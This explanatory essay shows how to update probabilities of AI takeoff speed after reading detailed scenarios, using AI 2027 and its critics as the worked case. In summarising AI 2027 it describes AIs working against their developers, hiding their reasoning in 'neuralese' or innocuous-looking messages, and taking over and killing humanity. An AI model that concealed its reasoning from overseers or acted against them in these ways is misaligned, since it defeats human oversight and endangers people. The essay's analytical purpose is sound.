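# Updating forecasts of AI takeoff speed from detailed scenarios

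## Takeoff speed, forecast distributions and AI scenarios

"Takeoff" is the period that begins when AI systems automate the research that produces better AI systems, and ends when they far exceed human ability. Takeoff speed is how quickly this happens. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Forecasters still disagree about whether takeoff would last months or decades, or stall partway. A short takeoff would leave little time to react. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, warns that AI capabilities could advance faster than safety research, deliberation inside AI companies and society's ability to respond.

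Forecasters usually state their views on takeoff speed as probabilities, such as the chance that takeoff lasts less than a year. The accounts that most people have read are scenarios, which are dated, step-by-step stories with more detail than their writers expect to come true exactly. Scenarios don't include a method for updating these probabilities, and working one out takes some preparation.

### Where takeoff starts and ends

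Forecasters have not agreed on which milestones mark the start and end of takeoff, so each forecast has to specify its own. The milestones in the table below come from the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative model by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group. "Research taste" means skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
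|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Replace a leading AI company's whole coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Match the top human researcher's taste as well, so that the company no longer needs human researchers |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | Lead the company's top researcher by twice that researcher's lead over the median one |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Equal or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
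| Superintelligence (ASI) | Lead the best humans by twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Unless a source sets other end points, takeoff speed means the time from AC to ASI.

People who agree on when every milestone arrives can still give different takeoff lengths, because they measure between different milestones. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) lists the dates at which one story, *AI 2027*, reaches each milestone. It starts from the superhuman coder (SC), which is somewhat more demanding than AC. To reach SC, the company must be able to run thirty of these coders for every human researcher it has, using 5% of its computing budget, with each finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best human coder. In the story, SC arrives in March 2027, SAR in August, SIAR in November and ASI in December. Someone who counts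 from SC to ASI gets nine months, while someone who thinks takeoff begins only when AI has taken over all of AI research counts from August and gets four.

### Takeoff speed is not a timeline

A timeline forecasts when AC will arrive, while takeoff speed describes how long it then takes to get from AC to superintelligence (ASI). Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Project's model, gave forecasts for both in December 2025. His median date for AC was mid-2032, with a 10% chance that it would come by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after 2085. These dates don't determine how long the step from AC to ASI would take. A person can consistently expect AC in 2045 and ASI six months later, or AC next year and ASI in 2060.

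In the model, early arrival of AC and fast takeoff still tend to coincide, partly because the assumptions that let automation speed up research before full coding automation also let it do so afterwards. Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland's colleague, isn't sure this is right. He suspects that a late AC might bring an extremely fast takeoff, because the world would have far more computing power for it to use by then. So the people who built the model disagree about even the direction of this relationship, or are at least unsure of it. Evidence that AC will come later than expected is a reason to change the timeline forecast, but whether to change the takeoff forecast needs separate thought.

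### Reasons for a fast or a slow takeoff

The main reason to expect a fast takeoff is a feedback loop in which AI systems that do AI research produce better AI systems, which do the research faster still. Much of this loop can run on existing hardware, since a company can use a better algorithm almost at once, while a better chip takes a long time to manufacture at scale. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that people working without AI help, on fixed hardware, would need about 4 years to get from SC to SAR (unless the first SC was already a SAR), then 19 years to reach SIAR and 95 more to reach ASI. They also guessed that AI help would speed up algorithmic progress 5 times at SC, 25 at SAR, 250 at SIAR and 2,000 at ASI. With these speed-ups, the median time from SC to ASI is about thirteen months.

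The reasons to expect a slow takeoff are all bottlenecks. Researchers have to run experiments, which need computing power, and an unlimited supply of free programmers doesn't create more of it. Ideas get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. Ord adds the time it takes to get from one AI system to its improved successor, because growth can't approach a vertical asymptote unless that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Outside the laboratory, factories take time to build and businesses take time to change how they work. Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, rejects this picture but describes it fairly in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. In this picture, AIs get a little smarter, automate a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and use that to get a little smarter again, over decades. He replies that cleverer researchers get more out of the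 same hardware. His support for this is modest. He lists ways it might work and cites a survey in which AI researchers guessed how much faster they would go with many AI helpers but no extra computing power, and most answered "somewhat".

A simple calculation shows how much hangs on the balance between these forces. Let $T$ be the time that AI takes to double the speed-up it gives to AI research, and let $b$ be the length of each doubling divided by the length of the one before. If $b$ is below 1, the doublings get shorter and shorter, and even an endless series of them fits into a finite time:

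$$T + bT + b^2T + \dots = \frac{T}{1-b}$$

With a first doubling of three months and $b = 0.7$, an endless series of doublings would take ten months in total, though physical or practical limits would end the series somewhere. With $b = 1.2$, the tenth doubling alone takes more than fifteen months. The assumptions behind the April 2025 forecast amounted to a $b$ of about 0.7. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, the central estimate was 1.2, counting improvements in research taste alone, and $b$ fell below 1 in 38% of simulations. Growth in computing power makes takeoff in that model faster than a $b$ of 1.2 suggests. Even so, the forecasters' uncertainty includes both doublings that speed up and doublings that slow down, so a single number for takeoff speed would hide most of what they believe.

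### *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which builds AIs mainly to speed up its own AI research. In early 2026 they make its algorithmic progress 50% faster. In February 2027 China steals OpenBrain's best model. In March OpenBrain has a superhuman coder and runs 200,000 copies of it, but its algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns to coding labour. By June progress is ten times as fast, and by September a new system that is better at AI research than any human has made it about fifty times as fast.

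Researchers then find signs that this system is working against them. Someone leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using it. The story has two endings from this point. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using the system and has superintelligence by December 2027. Its AIs spread through government and industry, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer way of building AI, and humans stay in control, with some luck. In an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland gave several reasons for including the second ending. One was that he worried a single ending would make readers think the authors were more confident than they were.

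The numerical supplements published alongside the story treat timelines and takeoff speed separately. The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* estimates when a superhuman coder will arrive. The *Takeoff Forecast* assumes that one arrives in March 2027 and estimates what follows. Its median date for ASI is April 2028, four months later than in the story, and its 80% interval runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. The story doesn't include this wide interval, although its notes say that events in 2027 could plausibly go up to about five times slower or faster.

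Lifland told AXRP that the takeoff forecast came fairly late, so the story mostly wasn't written to illustrate the model's output. He said the forecast helped the team space the milestones but served mainly to explain their reasoning. They changed little in the story because making its takeoff twice as fast or twice as slow would have required a great deal of rewriting. The story and the supplement therefore express largely the same judgments by largely the same people.

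### *AI as Normal Technology*

The best-known gradual counterpart, *AI as Normal Technology*, came out in the same month. In it, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world roughly as electricity and the internet did, through years of steady adoption. Narayanan's slides on the argument, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguish between inventing a method, making useful products and spreading them among users. There is a big gap between an invention, such as a language model, and a product, such as a code editor built around it. People then have to adopt the product and adapt to it, which takes longer still.

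Narayanan and Kapoor give no alternative dates, but they doubt that the last stage of progress toward AI as able as top humans across the board can happen inside a laboratory. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an article by Lifland, Larsen and colleagues from both camps, reports the pair's view that such AI would have to learn from the real world, and that the real world would determine how fast it could improve. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and think this more likely if AI systems come to improve themselves recursively.

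According to the same article, the two sides disagree little about the short run. Both expect AI to behave like a normal technology until it gets close to top human ability in all areas. Until then, they expect that as AI takes over one part of the research process, another part will become the bottleneck, so progress will speed up only moderately. Participants from both sides spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strong disagreements about the near term and found none. They disagree about what happens once AI does all of the research. A few years of rapid but not explosive progress would therefore do little to settle the dispute, since that is roughly what both sides predict.

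### A starting distribution

A probability distribution is a way to be uncertain in numbers. The forecaster divides the future into possibilities that don't overlap and that leave nothing out, then gives each one a share of 100%. Lifland's takeoff forecast of December 2025 fits into three such possibilities. The AI Futures Project's model, run with his own settings, gave a 26% chance of getting from AC to ASI in under a year and a 43% chance of doing so in under three. He then raised these to 30% and 60%. Subtraction gives the middle row, and whatever is left over goes in the last:

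| Time from AC to ASI | Model output | Lifland's overall view |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| 1 to 3 years | 17% | 30% |
| Longer than 3 years, or never | 57% | 40% |

The examples that follow start from the right-hand column, whose numbers all assume that AC arrives. The last row has to include "never" because some takeoffs may never finish and the shares must add up to 100%.

This is one forecaster's view, and a good part of it is judgment. Lifland nearly doubled the model's figure for the middle row, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip-making and of the wider economy, which he thinks could bring superintelligence within three years even where better research taste alone would not. Kokotajlo, who worked on the same model, doesn't trust it very much on timelines and trusts it even less on takeoff speed. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably put nearly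 all the probability in the last row. Lifland's numbers make a good example because he published them, they are simple, and they give every possibility enough weight to matter.

### Bayes's rule

Bayes's rule turns the probabilities that someone holds before seeing a piece of evidence (the prior) into the ones to hold afterwards (the posterior). It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a hypothesis is true with the probability that it is false. A 30% chance of a takeoff under one year leaves a 70% chance of anything else, so the odds are 30 to 70, or 3 to 7. The rule is then a single multiplication:

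$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if the hypothesis is true})}{P(\text{evidence if it is false})}$$

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the first AC turns out to be an excellent judge of which experiments to run, and a forecaster would have given this a 20% chance if takeoff was going to last under a year and a 10% chance otherwise. (Both figures are invented.) The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds go from 3:7 to 6:7, and the probability rises from 30% to 6/13, or about 46%. The probability doesn't double, because the ratio multiplies the odds.

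The two likelihoods affect the forecast only through their ratio. The forecaster would also have arrived at 46% if they had been 2% and 1%. If both had been 90%, the forecast would have stayed at 30%, however striking the news.

In the invented AC example, the evidence was clearly an event. A scenario is harder to classify as evidence, because nobody has observed a takeoff and a scenario is a story written by some well-informed people. *AI 2027* also doesn't point to a single row of the table. Its nine months from SC to ASI suggest the first row, though counting from the less demanding AC would give a somewhat longer period. The thirteen-month median in its supplement belongs in the second row. Its remark about the pace in 2027, applied to a one-year takeoff, gives a range of ten weeks to five years, which spans all three rows. How, if at all, should a reader who holds 30%, 30% and 40% change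 those numbers after reading *AI 2027*?

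## What a detailed scenario claims and how probable it is

*AI 2027* contains so many dates, figures and decisions that it has almost no chance of happening exactly as written, and its authors don't believe it will. The same is true of any equally detailed scenario, including one in which takeoff lasts thirty years, so the improbability of *AI 2027* is no reason to prefer a slower scenario. Whatever does happen will also be a sequence of events that nobody could have given more than a tiny probability beforehand.

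Defence planners develop responses to scenarios such as a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely they are. In a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend that officials use forecasts of human-level AI in the same way, as "scenario-structuring tools, not point estimates". This is sensible advice for deciding what to prepare for, but estimating the probability of a fast takeoff still requires working out which parts of the scenario that probability depends on and how probable those parts are.

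### Multiplying the steps

The conjunction rule says that two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. Adding a detail to a story can therefore only lower its probability or leave it unchanged, although psychologists have found that vivid detail often makes people think the opposite. To get the probability of a whole chain of steps, multiply the probability of the first by that of the second given that the first has happened, and so on (the vertical bar means "given"):

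$$P(A_1 \text{ and } A_2 \text{ and } A_3) = P(A_1) \times P(A_2 \mid A_1) \times P(A_3 \mid A_1 \text{ and } A_2)$$

If the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the probability of success at another, the probability that all of them succeed is the product of their individual probabilities. Ten steps at 80% each give $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. Twenty give about 1%, and fifty give about one chance in 70,000. *AI 2027* contains at least fifty specific claims, and few of them warrant a probability as high as 80%.

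The steps in a story about AI are rarely independent, however. Suppose there is a 75% chance that AI research is easy to automate, in which case each of the ten steps has a 95% chance of happening, and a 25% chance that it is hard, in which case each has a 35% chance. Taken alone, every step still has an 80% chance. But the chance that all ten happen is now

$$0.75 \times 0.95^{10} + 0.25 \times 0.35^{10} \approx 0.45$$

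This is four times the earlier answer, because each success is evidence that research is easy to automate, which makes the next success more likely. If the steps always succeeded or failed together, the chance of all ten would be 80%. Dependence can also lower the chance. For example, an advance that frightens a government into halting research makes the next advance less likely, and a scenario with many steps like that would have less than an 11% chance.

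The calculation also changes when a missed step has a substitute. In the earlier example of ten independent steps at 80% each, suppose each failed step has a 50% chance of being replaced by something that does the same job. Each stage then has a 90% chance of being completed, and the chance of reaching the end rises to $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. The story as written still has an 11% chance, and the other 24 points come from different stories with the same outcome.

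*AI 2027* has at least one step like this. In March 2027 OpenBrain gets an AI to reason in "neuralese", long lists of numbers that humans can't read. In a note to the story, the AI Futures Project suggests substitutes in case this never happens. Developers might train models to think in efficient artificial languages. Or they might train the models' English reasoning to look nice, and the models could learn to pass messages that seem harmless to anyone checking. In either case humans would lose sight of what the AIs were thinking, and the plot depends on that. The AI Futures Project also allows that the first AIs to automate AI research might still reason in honest English, which it says would make the story importantly different and more optimistic.

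### The conjunction objection

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus uses the conjunction rule to argue against the story, which he calls "a house of improbable longshots". He focuses on the darker ending, in which AIs have killed off humanity by 2035 and keep bioengineered human-like creatures in its place. He argues that this ending requires many separate things, including reliable AI agents, new forms of AI memory, particular political decisions, machines with particular motives and humans who don't fight back. He supposes, generously in his view, that there are eight such requirements with a 5% chance each. For simplicity, he treats them as independent, and he assumes that the whole scenario fails if any one of them does. The resulting probability is $0.05^8$, or about one in 26 billion.

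Marcus is right that the ending needs many things to happen, but his other premises are weaker. He doesn't estimate the eight probabilities one by one, and several requirements have a common cause, since whatever made AI agents reliable would probably help with other technical problems too. He also overstates what follows when a step fails. Elsewhere in the essay he says a late step would push the timeline back by years or even decades, which would delay the story rather than rule it out.

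More importantly for takeoff speed, a short takeoff doesn't require most of the items on his list. If good AI agents come late, the Automated Coder will too, but the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence could be the same. The machines' motives and human resistance mainly affect who is in charge afterwards.

Two of Marcus's complaints do concern takeoff. He says that the story presents a series of ever more impressive AIs without really explaining how anyone would build them. He also doubts that companies can train AIs on AI-generated data in every field. The method works for mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, but nobody can check an answer about how a 30% tariff would affect the world economy. In *AI 2027*, models overcome this obstacle in early 2027, when they become good enough at judging work that has no answer key. If they don't overcome it,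 AI could take over all coding and still lag behind experts in other fields for years, making the takeoff long. A reader who agrees with Marcus about this has a reason to move probability into the row for takeoffs longer than three years, whatever they think of the ending.

*My response to AI 2027*, by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2025), sets aside the debate about timelines, though Buterin expects superhuman AI later than 2027. He disputes a different premise, that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. In the story, cancer and ageing are curable by 2029, yet a quiet biological attack kills almost everyone in 2030. Buterin estimates that better air filtering, instant infection tests and stronger immune systems could together cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of ten to twenty, even without more exotic defences. If he is right,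 the "race" ending is much less likely. But his argument depends on technology advancing as fast as it does in the story, so someone could accept all of it and keep the probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40% for the length of takeoff.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that people shouldn't estimate a scenario's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its stages at all. The main example in *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, an online article about his argument, is the forecaster Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to get through and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and so at most a 2% chance overall. By late March 2016 Trump had got through four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance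 of getting through the remaining two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 75%.

The low starting estimate may have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people. According to the article, the mistake was more likely in the later stages. Silver should have asked how a candidate who had already won four times would do, but he probably pictured the weak candidate he expected in 2015. Even people who know to use conditional probabilities find this hard, because imagining a surprise changes their minds much less than seeing one.

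Yudkowsky also argues that people forget there may be a way around a stage. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, which Trump avoided by winning enough delegates. Yudkowsky adds that people are reluctant to use extreme probabilities. If someone splits an event with a 90% chance into ten stages, each stage needs a probability of about 99%. A forecaster who gives each stage only 90%, because anything higher seems overconfident, will end up at 35%. A motivated sceptic can get a lower answer by adding stages.

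In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman (2016) defends the method. Yudkowsky had attacked Kaufman's calculation, which listed everything that would have to go right for someone to revive him if his body were frozen at death. Kaufman replies that his probabilities were conditional, that businesses successfully use the same method to predict how many people will become customers, and that going through the steps keeps a forecaster from overlooking obstacles. He adds that two examples can't settle whether a method generally helps. But he agrees that it is really hard to imagine three surprises and then judge a fourth step as though they had happened.

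The multiplication rule is a theorem, so Kaufman is right that the error can't come from it. The error must come from the probabilities or the choice of stages, and Marcus's calculation is open to both criticisms. If seven of his eight longshots had already happened, hardly anyone would still give the last one 5%, because seven such surprises would suggest that their whole picture of AI was wrong. Keeping 5% for the first step and giving each later one 50% yields about 0.04%, ten million times his answer. That is still very small, so Marcus could have badly underestimated the probability and still be right that this ending won't happen.

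### Why the story is too smooth

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, agrees with much of *AI 2027* but calls its story "unrealistically smooth" in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which gives his own views and not the institute's. He compares the story to the plan for a building project, which assumes that each task will follow the last and leaves out accidents. His examples of what could go wrong include tariffs on AI chips, a terrorist attack, a war over Taiwan and the discovery that an important chief executive is a criminal. Some surprises, such as a hardware breakthrough, would speed AI up. But Harms thinks these can't speed it up as much as strict regulation or a collapse of civilisation could slow it down. He therefore expects a story without surprises to be too fast on balance.

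Adding a few surprises would make the story more realistic in how eventful it is, but each particular surprise would probably never happen. Harms therefore predicts that people will look back on *AI 2027* and find it too fast, because some unlikely event that it left out will have happened.

Lifland told AXRP that a vague forecast is more likely to be true, but a specific one gives people a definite hypothesis to examine. He said the team tried to make the story as plausible as possible at the chosen level of detail, which sometimes meant picking one of many unlikely options. For instance, they had to give the AIs particular goals, and Lifland recalled giving the ones they chose a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

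He also explained why a writer can't always choose the most likely event at each point. Suppose an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely option will never include it. Yet over thirty months, if the months are independent, the chance that it happens at least once is $1 - 0.97^{30}$, or about 60%. With five such events, each independent of the others, the chance that none happens in thirty months is about 1%. The uneventful history is still more probable than any other single history, but it greatly understates how eventful the period is likely to be. Lifland thought the team had probably included too few extraordinary events, though he noted that each extra one would have given critics something to mock.

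This problem is worse for the story's dates than for the length of its takeoff, because the takeoff lasts only nine months and unexpected events have more time to occur in the two years before it. If the chance of such an event is 3% a month, the chance of at least one in nine months is about 24%. The difference would be smaller if the takeoff itself provoked wars or emergency laws, which seems quite possible.

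### Why the authors chose 2027

The mode of a distribution is its most likely value. The median is the value with half of the probability on either side of it. In forecasts of when a technology will arrive, the mode is often earlier than the median, because each of the next few years can have a fairly high probability while the remaining probability is spread thinly over many later decades. The invented forecast below is an example.

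| Year the milestone arrives | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 17% | 25% |
| 2028 | 13% | 38% |
| 2029 | 10% | 48% |
| 2030 | 8% | 56% |
| Later, or never | 44%, with less than 8% in any one year | 100% |

The forecast's most likely year for the milestone is 2027, and its median is 2030. Someone with this forecast could write a story in which the milestone arrives in 2027 and still think there was a 75% chance that it would come later.

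*AI 2027* depicts an intelligence explosion in 2027, which was Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. By publication his median had moved to 2028, but 2027 was still his mode, and Alexander adds in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that "it would be annoying to change" the date. Other members of the team had medians between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. Alexander suggests thinking of the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that about four in five outcomes would be slower. In November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note to the story's opening page saying that 2027 had been its modal year and that its medians were somewhat later.

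All of this is about the date, but the AI Futures Project treated the pace within 2027 differently. During that year, AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at everything, which the project describes as "roughly our median guess". So although the project expected AC later than March 2027, it did not necessarily expect a much longer takeoff.

For takeoff speed, the mode also depends on how the forecaster divides the possibilities. In the starting distribution of 30%, 30% and 40%, the most likely row is the last, which covers takeoffs that last over three years or never finish. If the first two rows were merged, "under three years" would be the most likely, at 60%. The median falls between one and three years either way.

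### Four propositions to update on

Someone who says that *AI 2027* changed their mind could be referring to any of four propositions: that the story comes true, that its authors published it, that its reasoning holds up on inspection, or that events so far resemble it. Each has its own likelihood ratio, so a reader who confuses them can change their forecast a lot on weak evidence. The figures below are invented, except for the starting 30% probability of a takeoff in under one year.

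**The story comes true.** If this were certain, a takeoff under a year would be nearly certain too. But nobody can learn that the whole story is true until it is over, and a single wrong date is enough to show that it is false. Suppose a reader gives the literal story a probability of one in a thousand, which is far too generous, and then finds a mistake in it. All the stories with short takeoffs except this one are still possible, so the probability of a short takeoff falls to

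$$\frac{0.300 - 0.001}{1 - 0.001} \approx 0.299$$

Finding the mistake has lowered the forecast by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The reader knows for certain that the scenario was published, but this is evidence about takeoff speed only to the extent that well-informed people are more likely to write such a scenario when takeoff will be fast. If they have a 60% chance of writing it when takeoff will be fast and a 50% chance otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 1.2, and a 30% probability of fast takeoff rises to 34%. A reader who already knew the authors' opinions learns almost nothing from the publication.

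If a scenario's reasoning holds up on inspection, how much the forecast should change depends on which part the reader inspected. Suppose a reader who gives a short takeoff a 30% chance is about to check the argument that AI can greatly speed up research despite limited computing power. They expect a 60% chance of finding it convincing if takeoff is going to be short, and a 40% chance otherwise. If the argument convinces them, their forecast of a short takeoff should rise from 30% to 39%. If they are equally impressed by the account of how Chinese spies could steal an AI model, their forecast should stay the same.

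Events so far resemble *AI 2027*, but this supports a short takeoff only if the same events would have been less likely before a long one. For 2025 and 2026, the scenario mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. The AI Futures Project warns that its uncertainty grows substantially after 2026, when AI begins to speed up AI research in earnest. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much the same until then, so a close match over that period has a likelihood ratio near 1. Mismatches in the details are also weak evidence. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *My AI predictions for 2027* says the concrete details of *AI 2027* would probably be wrong even if it were right about very fast progress.

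### Reducing the story to what matters for takeoff

To find out which details matter, change one of them, keep the others fixed as far as possible, and ask whether the probabilities in the three rows would move. If they wouldn't, drop the detail. If they would, replace it with the most general claim that has the same effect on takeoff. The general claim includes the substitutes as well as the original step, so it is more probable. *AI 2027* reduces to about five such claims:

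| Detail in the story | General claim |
|---|---|
| 200,000 copies of a superhuman coder make algorithmic progress four times as fast | Automating coding speeds up research a lot, even with limited computing power |
| Five months later, an AI matches the best human researcher | AI acquires research taste soon after it takes over coding |
| Progress becomes ten times and then about fifty times as fast | AI help grows faster than new ideas become harder to find |
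| Models learn to judge work that has no answer key | Skill at coding and research extends to other cognitive tasks |
| OpenBrain keeps going despite warning signs | Nobody halts or greatly slows the research |

The newspaper leak, the biological weapon and the year 2027 are all omitted. The theft of OpenBrain's model remains only as a source of competitive pressure, which makes a halt less likely. Harms doubts that China would steal such a model by February 2027. He thinks China might instead start to nationalise its AI companies, which could provoke a similar American reaction, so he considers the theft unimportant to the rest of the story.

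The reader can put a probability on each claim, assuming that the claims above it hold. For a takeoff under one year, each claim has to hold strongly enough for the whole process to finish in that time. The probabilities might be 80%, 75%, 70%, 85% and 85%, which I invented so that they multiply to about 30%, the starting probability. Multiplying them this way assumes that so short a takeoff can happen only if all five claims hold. A reader who comes to think that ideas get harder to find more quickly than they had assumed might cut the third figure from 70% to 50%, which would lower the total to 22%. Yudkowsky's warning applies here too, because by the fourth claim AIs would already be doing research many times faster than people, and it is hard to imagine now how much that would change anyone's expectations about the next step.

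A reader can reject many of a scenario's details and still accept most of its speed, as Harms does in his month-by-month comments. He doubts that one company would be clearly ahead, that coding would be fully automated by March 2027 and that governments would understand what was happening. He also regards neuralese as a major uncertainty. Yet he expects events to go only slightly slower than in the story, with loss of human control most likely in 2028. He attributes most of the delay to bottlenecks, such as the computing power needed to combine the work of a growing number of AIs.

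## What reading a scenario can teach before events test it

Nobody can check most of what *AI 2027* claims about takeoff until AI has taken over coding at a leading company, but reading the scenario could reasonably change a forecast before then. It might serve as testimony, because its authors may know something the reader doesn't, or as argument, by getting the reader to notice what follows from facts they already knew. Unlike a good argument, which is equally good whoever makes it, testimony is only as reliable as the process that produced it.

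### Why the process behind a report matters

The Monty Hall problem is the standard illustration. A car is behind one of three doors, and a goat is behind each of the others. The player picks door 1. The host opens door 3, revealing a goat, and offers to let the player switch to door 2.

Suppose the host knows where the car is and always opens a door that the player didn't pick and that has a goat behind it. If the car is behind door 1, he could have opened either of the other doors, so the chance of his opening door 3 was 50%. If the car is behind door 2, he had to open door 3. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2 to 1 in favour of door 2, which now has a two-thirds chance of hiding the car, so the player should switch.

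If the host doesn't know where the car is and picked door 3 by tossing a coin, he had a 50% chance of opening it whether the car was behind door 1 or door 2. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and switching makes no difference. Another host might open a door only for players who have already picked the car, in which case switching always loses. The player should draw a different conclusion in each of the three cases, even though she sees the same open door and goat.

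Someone who comes across a fast-takeoff scenario has the same problem. In an invented example, twenty forecasters each have a 40% chance of predicting a fast takeoff if one is coming and a 20% chance if not, and their errors are independent. If a reader picks one forecaster at random and that person predicts a fast takeoff, the likelihood ratio is 2, which raises a 30% forecast of a takeoff under a year to 46%.

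But suppose everyone who expects a fast takeoff writes a scenario, nobody else does, and the reader learns only that at least one such scenario exists. The likelihood ratio is then

$$\frac{1-0.6^{20}}{1-0.8^{20}} \approx \frac{0.99996}{0.988} \approx 1.01$$

and the forecast rises from 30% to 30.2%. With twenty people who might write one, somebody almost certainly will, whatever takeoff turns out to be like.

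The reader could learn far more by finding out how many of the twenty expect a fast takeoff. The likelihood ratio is about 8 in favour of a fast takeoff if eight do, and about 6 against it if only four do. Readers can therefore judge *AI 2027* better as testimony if they know how many similarly informed people thought about takeoff and wrote a slower scenario, or wrote nothing.

### Which stories get written and read

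People who expect AI to change the world slowly have less reason to spend a year writing about it. Lifland used to correct for something like this. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), in 2021 he generally assumed that people working on AI and AI safety were biased or selected towards short timelines. By mid-2024 his median date for human-level AI had moved from 2038 to 2035, which he thinks was at least partly because he had spent time around people with shorter timelines. These remarks are about timelines, but the same selection probably affects opinions on takeoff speed, since the prospect of a fast takeoff is one of the main reasons people go into AI safety.

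Writers who are unsure how fast takeoff will be still have reasons to write about a fast one. Lifland told AXRP that his median time from AC to superintelligence was two years, with about a 20% chance that it would take more than ten. But he finds slow takeoffs less pressing, because people would have time to deal with them later, and in some cases harder to analyse. Those are sensible reasons for choosing what to work on, but they mean he might well have helped to write a fast story even if he had thought a slow takeoff considerably more likely.

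Fast stories may also be easier to write. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 looks like*, quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris asking for someone to write down what the world would be like, and how big its economy would be, in every year until an intelligence explosion. Shlegeris said he couldn't write a consistent, plausible story like this "for anything except a ridiculously fast takeoff". His difficulty is weak evidence for a fast takeoff. He may have struggled because a slow takeoff isn't really possible, but slow stories would be harder to write even if they were true. They have to cover factories, laws, jobs and many generations of AI over several decades, while a fast story can stop after two or three years.

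A scenario then has to find readers. Avin points out in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* that fictional accounts of AI's future suffer from the need to entertain their audiences. *AI 2027* isn't meant as fiction, but Alexander's rewriting probably contributed a lot to its success. Lifland told AXRP that the story got about as much attention as he would have expected in the best 10% of outcomes. A story about businesses gradually redesigning their paperwork would probably get less attention.

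The AI Futures Project offers $2,500 on its *About Us* page for a high-quality alternative scenario, and lists three earlier stories that would have qualified, including *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*. Lifland said that some people submitted alternatives but that he had hoped for better ones. The prize gives people who disagree a reason to write, so the lack of good slow scenarios is evidence against slow takeoff, but only slight evidence, because $2,500 is very little for months of work.

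According to the newsletter jasmi.news, some critics complain that *AI 2027* uses its authors' credentials to make doom seem inevitable. Credentials are a fair reason to take someone's opinion seriously, but they strengthen the evidence about takeoff speed only if they make the authors more likely to have written a slower story in a world where takeoff was going to be slow.

### How *AI 2027* was written

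Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo. In AXRP's interview, Lifland recalled two of Kokotajlo's reasons for expecting human-level AI in 2027. First, AIs already seemed very good at everything except long tasks that require them to notice and correct their own mistakes, and companies had not yet done much training on such tasks. Second, every benchmark Kokotajlo checked was on trend to reach its maximum score by 2027. These reasons concern when human-level AI will arrive much more than how quickly superintelligence would follow.

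The team wrote the story one period at a time until it reached an ending, then threw it away and wrote it again. They worked on the forecasts at the same time. By February 2025, Kokotajlo had moved his median to 2028 because of a model that Lifland was developing with the forecaster Nikola Jurkovic, although he thought recent events, such as a slowdown in the gains from training on more text, had probably made him receptive to it. An early practice version of the story had based its takeoff on a simplified form of a model by the researcher Tom Davidson. Kokotajlo and Lifland later couldn't remember whether their own modelling had changed how quickly the milestones followed one another.

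Because of this history, a reader can infer the authors' view from the nine months between the superhuman coder and superintelligence only to within a factor of two or so. They would presumably have rewritten the story if their modelling had convinced them that nine months was absurd, but changing the pace meant so much rewriting that they might have kept nine months even if they had come to prefer eighteen. Their forecasts are a more direct and precise source for their opinion.

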